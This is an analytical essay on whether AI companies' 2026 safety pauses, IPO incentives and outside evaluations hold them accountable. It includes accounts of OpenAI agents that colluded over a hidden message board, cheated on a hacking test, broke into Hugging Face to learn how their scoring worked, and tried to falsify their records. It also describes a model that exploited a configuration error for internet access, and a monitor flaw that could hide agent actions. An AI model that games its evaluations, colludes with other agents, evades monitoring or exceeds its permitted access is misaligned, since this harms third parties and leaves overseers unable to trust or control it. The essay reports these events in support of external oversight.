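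Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since a pause by the most careful company might let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one when AI was advancing quickly and stopping would have hurt it badly. Anyone who relied on the promise in 2023 to argue that the law need not interfere would have been wrong.

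### The pauses of 2026

The companies behaved better later that year than these promises suggest. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But it did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and the attack had become public. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

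OpenAI paused training again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with models cut off from the internet. If the pause did last 11 days, OpenAI stopped about five days before the public heard of the problem. That timing makes this pause slightly better evidence than the August one, though the company was already under scrutiny and may have expected the news to come out.

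The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is even better evidence. OpenAI had planned to release the new version of its best model in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that the company had called off the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The model had not harmed any customers, and OpenAI gave up the launch just after Anthropic had released a strong competitor. But the delay was short. On 2 December, Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) listed "Astra and Sol 6.2 models" among those OpenAI was offering. It is unclear how much the 6.2 model draws on the shelved one.

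In its latest delay, Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it may wait longer if its security has not improved enough by then. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, a noticeable share of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had in September. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

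techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for delaying training. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article does accept that Anthropic moved the date, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

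The prospectus also gives a less flattering reason for the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed it to better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use stolen weights to harm the public or give them to a competitor, so any company has commercial reasons to guard them. Amodei's essay adds a second purpose, improving the model's alignment. Time spent on alignment is better evidence that Anthropic will delay its own work for the safety of other people.

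Anthropic has made sacrifices that are harder to explain by self-interest. Nolan (2026) describes one in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*: the company refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results so far. In October, Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If he is right, Anthropic made that sacrifice before the attack on Hugging Face made caution popular.

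Anthropic's lobbying was less admirable. According to techtrenches.dev, Politico reported in October that the company had been promoting a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Critics said the bill would weaken parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. The company said it would revise that part of the draft, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. In his essay, he also concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

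Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. In February it withdrew a promise to pause, and it then delayed its next model without having promised to. But Amodei presents the new measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so the company could end them as easily as it ended the pledge.

### What shareholders change

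Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Public shareholders usually want profits soon, and the company has warned them that safety measures may slow it down and reduce its revenue. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty.

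Those investors can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. Mowshowitz explains that one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake chooses most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. This arrangement also leaves the public depending on the founders' judgement.

Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the agreements. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Revenue was growing fast enough to make the payments look affordable, but only if the company keeps selling better models. A company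 with such bills can survive a six-week delay far more easily than a two-year one.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to techtrenches.dev. The rise does not show that investors like caution, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day, and investors had already learned of a delay from the prospectus a month earlier.

### Where safety and profit diverge

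Accidents are bad for business, so even a selfish company has reasons to prevent them. OpenAI lost weeks of training in 2026 after its agents misbehaved. California has also sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

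That warning also shows a limit to the argument. If an accident at one company harms all the companies, each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But each also pays the full cost of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to take too few.

There is also a limit to what a company can lose. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and reduces the chance of a disaster by $d$. The disaster would do harm worth $H$, and the company would lose everything it has, $V$, if it had to pay that much or more. A company that cares only about money will take the precaution if

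$$d \times \min(H, V) > c,$$

whereas the public would want it to do so whenever $d \times H > c$. Take a company worth $1 trillion and a precaution that costs $2 billion and makes a disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the precaution is worth $10 billion to the public but at most $1 billion to the company, which will skip it.

The two calculations could agree on a smaller disaster, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei feared from a swarm of agents, if the courts made the company pay in full. Insurance might help, but Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. No payment could make up for the worst case. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The risk of extinction therefore gives a fund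 manager no financial reason to prefer the safer company.

Another gap is harm to people who are not customers, even when it is small enough for a company to pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly what the law requires, since a prospectus is meant to protect investors. As a result, though, harm to workers or voters appears in the document mainly as a possible cost to the company. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

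The people who run these companies care about more than money, and several of them plainly fear the technology. The calculation describes the pressure on them, and their decisions show how far they resist it. So far their companies have accepted delays of weeks or months, but none is known to have given up a product that would have made it rich.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be expensive decisions that companies made for safety before any incident became public. Outsiders now usually hear of such decisions from the company itself, months later. A company could give an outside auditor its planned dates for training and release, and the auditor would record every change and the reason the company gave at the time. Outsiders could then check a claim like Amodei's about Mythos.

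The record would also have to include the arguments that safety staff lost. A company that publicises three delays may have overruled its safety team thirty times, and someone who sees only the delays would think too well of it. If the auditor knew how often staff objected, how often they won and how much money was at stake each time, she could test whether they won less often as the sum grew. A steep drop would mean that the company's interests were bending its decisions. If staff won about as often when a delay was expensive as when it was cheap, there would be much less reason for suspicion about who pays them.

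## What policy and evaluation specialists can find out and change

An auditor who asks why a company released a model needs enough expertise to tell a good reason from a bad one, as well as access to the evidence. Outside experts showed in 2026 that they can acquire the expertise when they found flaws in OpenAI's safeguards and worked out much of what its agents had done to Hugging Face. However, they had access only to what the company agreed to show them.

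### From a test to a rule

Evaluators start with a question, such as whether a model could help an amateur break into a company's network. They turn the question into tasks with results they can check, let the model attempt each task several times, and read the records of its attempts to see whether it completed the task as intended. They also test the safeguards by trying to make the model do things it should refuse.

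METR, the nonprofit that Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon is $h$, the chance that the model completes a task of length $t$ is roughly

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$, for example, a model would complete a third of four-hour tasks.

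The figure depends partly on judgement. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test. A minister can't do much with either number unless somebody explains the difference. Government institutes, which run their own tests and advise ministries, do this as part of their job.

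Policy specialists turn evaluators' findings into rules. They have to decide which models a rule covers, who does the testing, which results require precautions, and what happens to a company that ignores the rule. A good evaluator may not know how to write a rule that would survive a lawsuit.

Experts in biosecurity and cyber defence can reduce harm whatever an AI model does. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which works equally well whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Mowshowitz notes that the United States now has a national policy on such screening. He also quotes OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had developed working attacks on 948 weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, along with suggested repairs. They can fix the software without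 understanding the model, and the repairs protect against human criminals as well as runaway AI agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered a place where they could leave each other messages.

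Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

To pass their test, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the proof without doing the task, but they expected the scoring program to read their records and reject a proof obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed by cheating without attacking anyone.

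Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but thought it would help the group. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators read showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people.

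Evaluators who tested one agent at a time could not have discovered most of this. Researchers told Axios, for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Prevention also requires understanding why the agents cooperated.

### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 agents' records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice in August, for six days in total, and eventually gave them about 1,300 records, including the agents' reasoning. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake. Until their third visit, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of the agents'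 project, but it was usually the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless or whether the attack was part of a pattern. California's attorney general alleges that it was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro.

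About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating it was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

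The investigators also had far too much to read. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and one gave a misleading account of a plainly malicious act. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents were lying, but could not rule it out. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Builders have the same problem, since OpenAI's staff can't read millions of pages either.

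OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions, and it was honest of them to disclose this influence. Investigators with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about being invited back.

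It is hard to tell whether the investigation changed what OpenAI did. The company announced a pause in some of its training on 18 August, eight days before the report came out, but it had already seen private versions of the findings, which may have influenced the decision.

A separate review gives clearer evidence that outsiders with good access can improve a frontier lab's safeguards. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, with access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired all the flaws that affected safeguards in use. But the two organisations had not verified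 the repairs, and they published only a broad summary of the 61-page report they gave the company.

### Tests by government institutes

In 2023 Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. It tests models by agreement with the companies, often before release. Its experts have become good at measuring how well safeguards work. In December 2025 they reported that they had needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They had still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

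Companies have acted on such findings. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had rebuilt part of its safeguards because of an attack the British and American institutes discovered.

The release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 shows how little the institute can do when it runs out of time. Its testers found a way past the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version of those safeguards. The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word that they worked, though the company said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. A regulator with the power to delay the release could have insisted that the institute check it too.

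Testing just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, so evaluators would need to know, for instance, whether the company monitors every agent it runs.

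Access had begun to improve before the attack. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning.

### Scientists who advise governments

Most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model, so they need someone to summarise what is known. The International AI Safety Report was meant to do this. Bengio chairs it and leads the experts who write it, and they have the final say over the text. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. A sceptic might suspect that Bengio's well-known views on AI influence the choice of writers. The panel lets governments with other views object, but not overrule him.

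More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. It describes the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. An annual review is better at correcting long-standing misunderstandings than at dealing with new dangers. For example, the attack on Hugging Face gave ministers an urgent problem five months after the report appeared, too late for it to cover.

The United Nations has its own scientific panel, with a wider membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over the objection of the United States. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call for candidates, and no more than two may have the same nationality. People from countries without a frontier lab can therefore help describe risks that they also bear. But the panel reviews existing research and can't demand access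 to a model. Both groups of scientists can tell governments which risks to worry about, but they depend on other people to examine what the companies are doing.

### What OpenAI promised and what it provided

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators working inside OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these included time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is sensible for security flaws, because criminals could exploit a flaw that was published before it was fixed.

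On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards
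- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of alignment
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training

Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of a few models, at least one of them unreleased. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more. Transluce also can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

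The rules on talking to staff are stricter still. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which may also discourage staff from talking.

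One of those three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and thinks well of the assessors, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a sceptical public would most want to know.

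OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. That is a good reason to make evaluators use the company's own computers, but a weaker reason for the company to choose whom they interview. OpenAI says it gives assessors source code when their work requires it, and code may be worth more to a rival than a conversation about safety.

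The assessments have some independence, contrary to what Mother Jones suggests. Transluce takes no payment, controls its report's conclusions and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unedited version of the report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly. These rights will let readers know where the gaps in the assessments are, but won't fill them. The gaps may be large. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

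### Better access and a heavily redacted report

METR had much better access to Anthropic in an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

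In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it disagrees with the company on one important point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI makes progress twice as fast as before. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The confidence interval includes a twofold speedup, so the benchmark scores can't show whether the threshold has been met.

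Other people can't easily check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His argument has some force, since a report about a dangerous race shouldn't speed it up. But Anthropic could show the missing evidence to a government institute without revealing it to rivals such as OpenAI.

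METR's assessment gave the public an independent estimate and led some people to call for new laws. It probably didn't cause Anthropic to postpone training its next model, because the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus before METR published.

### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue in the year to September. The Commission has been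 able to enforce these rules only since August 2026.

The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was not meant for customers, so the Commission might have had trouble examining it. The power to withdraw a product is also of limited use against harm that happens during development.

Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits. An audit can show whether a company follows its safety plan, but the plan itself may be bad. If companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason not to upset them. An auditor's report can embarrass a company or give the state grounds to act, but the auditor can't stop a release.

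California's registry of auditors can help people find out who is doing audits and whether they are fit to do them. That will matter more as audits become common, but the registry doesn't give anyone access to a lab or the power to stop a model.

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. OpenAI says its new assessments help meet its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, however, so a company that shut out its auditor would not be breaking the law. Of these four arrangements, only the European one lets a public authority both examine a model and order its withdrawal.

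### Dependence on the labs

Evaluators often learned their trade at the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the American institute. This experience is useful because people who have trained models know where to look for problems. But former colleagues may share the same blind spots, and an evaluator who hopes to return to a lab has a reason to soften criticism of it. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

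Companies can also acquire the organizations that check them. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire must care what OpenAI thinks of its work, and it says the main audience for that work is OpenAI's own researchers.

Money also limits what specialists can examine. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI provided free. Without that help, a small nonprofit would have had to pay for the computing or read far fewer of the records. The British government started its institute with £100 million, a large budget for a public research body but far less than one percent of what Anthropic must pay for cloud computing each year.

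As models improve, evaluators also need longer and harder tasks, which take months to write and check. The uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon came partly from a shortage of such tasks. More money would help, but evaluators still couldn't write a test that will be difficult for next year's models.

### How to tell whether outsiders make a difference

One way to find out whether outsiders know enough is to have a company's staff and an outside team search the same model for flaws without consulting each other. If the staff find $a$ flaws, the outsiders find $b$, and $m$ of these are the same, the total number is roughly

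$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}.$$

Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose the staff find 20 flaws and the outsiders find 15, including 10 that the staff also found. The estimate is 30 flaws in total. Together the two teams have found 25, so about five remain. The outsiders found five flaws that the staff missed, which is a strong argument for including them. If they had found only flaws that the staff already knew about, their main contribution would be to tell the public. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

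Outsiders can find flaws without having any power. The best evidence that they have power would be a company delaying or altering a scheduled release because of an outside finding. The evaluators would need to record the finding before the launch and then confirm that the company's repair worked. The British institute found a flaw in GPT-5.5 but could not confirm the repair, and METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, not an outside finding.
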